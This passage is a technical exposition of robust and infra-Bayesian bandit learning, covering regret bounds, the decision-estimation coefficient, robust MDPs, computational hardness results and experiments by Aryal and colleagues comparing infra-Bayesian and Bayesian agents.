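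A stochastic bandit cannot represent this problem, because the traffic at each crossing has no fixed distribution. Adversarial algorithms for infinitely many arms usually require the reward in each round to depend on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. But here a small change to the lights might send every driver to the other crossing. Kosoy assumes neither a fixed distribution nor a regular reward within each round, but still requires the credal set to depend on the arm in a regular way, and uses a weaker benchmark.

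### Optimism about hypotheses

Many algorithms for stochastic bandits choose optimistically. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm (UCB) picks the arm with the highest score, where an arm's score is its average reward so far plus an allowance for error. With rewards between −1 and 1, the allowance is 2√(ln T / n) after n pulls. The chosen arm is good if its score is accurate, and further pulls will lower the score if it is too high.

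Kosoy's *imprecise UCB* is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst case within each hypothesis:

1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and select its best arm.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Stop when some remaining hypothesis fits the average much worse than chance could explain. Discard every hypothesis whose misfit is too large to be chance, and return to step 1.

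The true hypothesis almost certainly survives, so the selected one guarantees at least V. As long as the average outcome fits the selected hypothesis, the average reward is at least V, apart from random error. If the outcomes stop fitting it, the agent eventually discards that hypothesis. A false hypothesis therefore does little harm unless the outcomes contradict it, and the agent may never learn the true credal sets.

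This algorithm requires each hypothesis to specify the credal sets by linear equations for the expected outcome. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the expected cross traffic and another fixes the expected sum of beach and cinema trips. Let Z be the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W the number of independent equations for each arm. For large T, the regret is then at most of order

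$$\frac{R}{s}\, Z^2\, W^{5/6} \sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of arms does not appear. R resembles the condition number of a matrix, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors, and s measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

A small angle makes learning harder. If the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equation describes a line that just touches it, only one outcome is allowed. Moving the line inwards by 0.01 allows every outcome on a chord of length 0.28, so a tiny error in the equation can cause a large error in the worst case. Kosoy proved lower bounds showing that any bound of this form must depend on R, s and Z, though not necessarily as strongly.

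Inequalities can be much harder to learn than equations. Kosoy gives a family of problems in D dimensions whose hypotheses approach single inequalities, and shows that every algorithm's average regret over the family grows at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 this is T^0.9, which is close to no learning. The simplest intervals in this literature, such as "the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7", are inequalities, so her main theorem does not cover them unless they arise from equations in a larger set of outcomes.

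### Learning only what stays constant

*Learning under Ambiguity* (2007), by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, separates what an agent can learn about its environment from what it cannot. The agent has a set of priors over a constant parameter and a set of possible likelihoods, any of which may apply in each period. It compares each combination of a prior and a sequence of likelihoods with the combination that best explains the data, discards those that explain the data much less well, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. Ambiguity can therefore persist however much data the agent sees.

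For example, suppose the agent draws from a new urn of ten balls each day. Eight balls keep their colours from day to day, and somebody chooses the colours of the other two each day. If 60% of the draws are red, then four, five or six of the constant balls could be red. Epstein and Schneider's rule eventually favours five, because it compares the possibilities as if the two variable balls always matched the colour drawn, and five fits the data best on that assumption. The agent still treats the daily probability of red as anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

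The parameter corresponds to a hypothesis in a robust bandit, and the likelihoods correspond to the distributions in that hypothesis's credal sets. But Epstein and Schneider were modelling how ambiguity-averse people, such as investors, behave, and they did not bound regret. A robust-bandit learner also has to decide which arms to try, because it sees only the outcomes of the arms it picks.

Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband came closer to Kosoy's problem by studying repeated zero-sum games in which the agent does not know the payoffs but sees its opponent's move after each round. They used the same maximin benchmark and proved a regret bound of order √T for games with finitely many moves. Their setting is a special case of Kosoy's. She shows that regret can grow only logarithmically for classes of games with a positive *gap*, which roughly means that a hypothesis can lead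 the agent to a bad choice only if it predicts noticeably different outcomes for that choice. However, the bound's coefficient is large: about 2,600 divided by the gap for two moves per player, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A general theory of learnability

Appel and Kosoy dropped the requirement for linear equations in 2025. They extended the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and others had introduced for ordinary models. Suppose the agent's current estimate is M̂, which predicts an expected reward f̂(a) for each action a. One version of the coefficient is

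$$\min_p \max_M \Big( V(M) - E_{a\sim p}\big[\hat f(a)\big] - \gamma\, E_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a) \to M(a))\big] \Big)$$

The agent chooses probabilities p for its actions. The first two terms give its regret if the model M is true and f̂ is accurate. The last term subtracts a credit for information. D measures how far the estimate's predictions lie outside M's credal set. If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose p so that any model that would cause high regret also predicts outcomes noticeably different from the estimate's, which lets the agent test that model.

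A robust model, unlike an ordinary one, can allow predictions that are persistently too optimistic. Suppose a true model allows any average reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm really pays 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never violates the model, but it is always too high. Appel and Kosoy's estimator therefore works like a prediction market with two kinds of bettor. Each model has a bettor that profits when the market's predictions stray outside the model's credal sets, and a pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If a true model's bettor or the pessimist could keep profiting, its wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible, so neither kind of error can last.

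Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. But if the agent can make its estimates accurately enough, the coefficient determines whether any algorithm can have regret that grows like T^q for some q below 1. They also reduced the Z² in Kosoy's bound for linear equations to Z.

These learners use plain credal sets as hypotheses, and learn by discarding hypotheses or by moving wealth between bettors. None of them uses the infra-Bayesian update rule or needs bonuses.

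### Learning a robust MDP

An agent that knows nature's options in a rectangular robust MDP can plan one step at a time. Learning those options is harder. Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied a learner that interacts directly with a robust MDP. According to Appel and Kosoy, Lim, Xu and Mannor assumed that each transition either has a fixed distribution or comes from a set that the agent already knows, so the agent need not learn the sets. "Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games" dropped that assumption. In these games the agent never sees its opponent's actions, which fits the case where the opponent represents nature.

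Suppose the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, the work on Markov games gave a regret bound of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), and Appel and Kosoy's bound is of order H√(S³AT). One factor of H in the improvement comes from assuming that some permitted behaviour of nature keeps the expected total reward from any point in an episode to its end at or below 1, whatever the agent does.

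If we cancel that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The change from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2) is therefore more useful as evidence of what is possible than for choosing an algorithm when there are few episodes.

To get this bound, Appel and Kosoy replace each robust MDP with a much simpler model. For each state and step, the simpler model specifies one recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of that action's reward and a value assigned to the next state. It makes no predictions about other actions. Low regret on the simpler model implies low regret on the original, so the agent can ignore everything in the original that isn't needed for the regret guarantee.

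Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. An algorithm for zero-sum games runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, but its agent must see the opponent's action. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret without that information.

### How much computation does learning need?

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, an October 2026 paper by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, gives a polynomial-time learner for one linear case. In this case, the arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations relate the arm to the expected outcome. The set of solutions to these equations must also not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes.

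The learner stores an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and outcomes it has found possible. A simple version plays an arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. There are only about log n enlargements, because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor. Regret is at most about n in a block where the ellipsoid is enlarged and about √n in any other block. Over T rounds, the total is about n log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) for the best n.

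A better version charges outcomes for lying far from the ellipsoid's centre instead of excluding those outside it. It picks the arm x with the highest score

$$\min_y \big( r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y) \big)$$

where p(x, y) is the squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the ellipsoid's size in that direction. This charge plays the same role as the energy penalty in robust control. The learner can now end a block as soon as the outcomes are informative enough. Each block costs about λ, and each round adds about 1/λ. With about log T blocks, choosing λ = √T gives a total of order √T up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving the bound from T^(2/3) to √T, working from their notes.

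They also show that small generalisations are NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a *simplex*, the shape of the set of all distributions over finitely many results.
- The arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. If they form a simplex, Exp3 on its corners is efficient.
- The equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis's parameters.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give another example in which planning is easy but learning is hard. The simplex result limits applications the most, because a hypothesis about finitely many possible observations naturally has this form. It does not rule out fast algorithms for particular hypotheses with more structure.

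The table lists the assumptions that each recent result dropped.

| Earlier setting | Assumption | Result that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic linear bandits | Each arm has a fixed expected reward | Kosoy |
| Adversarial linear bandits | Rewards are linear in the arm in every round | Kosoy |
| O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband's games | Each player has finitely many moves | Kosoy |
| Lim, Xu and Mannor's robust MDPs | The agent knows nature's sets in advance | The work on Markov games, with a better rate in T from Appel and Kosoy |
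| Kosoy's linear robust bandits | Linear equations define the credal sets | Appel and Kosoy |
| Kosoy's linear robust bandits | Computing time is unlimited | *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, for balls and linear rewards |

### A first working agent

Manish Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Their May 2026 paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tests it on problems with no changing state. Unlike the learners above, the agent uses a-measures and the infra-Bayesian update rule. With a single a-measure, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

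In one test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Nature can change both probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of an extreme value for each arm. An agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 takes the first arm, and loses an expected 0.5 per round relative to the best arm if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent's expected loss is at most 0.3 per round.

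This comparison depends on the choice of Bayesian prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm. Both kinds of agent can have linearly growing regret because neither changes its choice. By the maximin standard, however, the infra-Bayesian agent has no regret, since no agent that knew only the ranges could guarantee more than 0.4.

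The *trap bandit* involves some learning, because the agent does not know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The table gives the median regret of the agents that always pick the arm they currently value most, measured against the best policy for the true world.

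| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian median regret | Infra-Bayesian median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

These numbers fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the safe arm's 0.3. A regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, and 609.6 to about 63 pulls. The misinformed Bayesian agent keeps pulling that arm until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky. Other Bayesian agents explored by *Thompson sampling*, which picks each arm with the probability that it is best. With the wrong prior they did little better, and their median regret was 595.2.

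The prior has to be very wrong to produce this result. For a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which, the better-looking arm is worth 0.7 − 10α, where α is the probability it assigns to a risky world. The agent therefore avoids that arm whenever α is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that considered risky and safe worlds equally likely would choose the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent.

Caution loses more reward in safe worlds. The worse arm gives 0.4 less per pull there, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it in 99 of 100 rounds. The agent learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because it treats "safe or risky" as one ambiguous hypothesis. A learner with low maximin regret on separate "safe" and "risky" hypotheses would eventually have to use the better arm in a safe world. But these 100-round runs are too short for that, because the chance of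 seeing no catastrophe in a risky world falls below 5% only after about 300 pulls.

These two tests compared worst-case choice only with Bayesian baselines. They therefore show what it can gain and lose relative to choice based on a prior, but not whether a-measures do better than an ordinary robust algorithm that uses the same sets. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds remain linear.

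Their Newcomb test uses the payoffs from the earlier example, with a predictor that responds to the agent's probability of taking one box. The agent chose correctly, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above the 0.55 threshold found earlier and both boxes when it was below. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and each policy had a single distribution, so there was no worst case to consider. The test confirms that the program can directly represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy, without the Nirvana trick. An agent that follows evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction, also takes one box here.

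### What the guarantees leave out

The regret bounds still assume that the agent's class contains a true hypothesis, though Appel and Kosoy's method for infinite classes helps with small errors. They select finitely many models and enlarge each credal set to include every distribution within a distance ε of it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this lowers a model's guarantee by at most about 1.4ε per round, so an agent can tolerate a small error by accepting a slightly lower guarantee in every round. A model that is badly wrong in rare situations would need a much larger ε.

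The bounds also do not cover permanent mistakes. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. One door leads to a reward of 1 in each of T rounds, and the other leads to no reward. If the agent picks the left door with probability x, its expected regret is (1 − x)T when the left door is good and xT when the right door is good. One of these is at least T/2, so no algorithm has low regret on both hypotheses.

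Combining the two hypotheses into a single credal set removes the regret without helping the agent. If nature can see which door the agent picks, the best guarantee is zero, and every policy achieves it. Bayesian learners face the same difficulty, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer them. The agent needs either evidence about the doors that it can get without opening one, or a third option known to be safe. The robust MDP results avoid the problem because each episode starts afresh.
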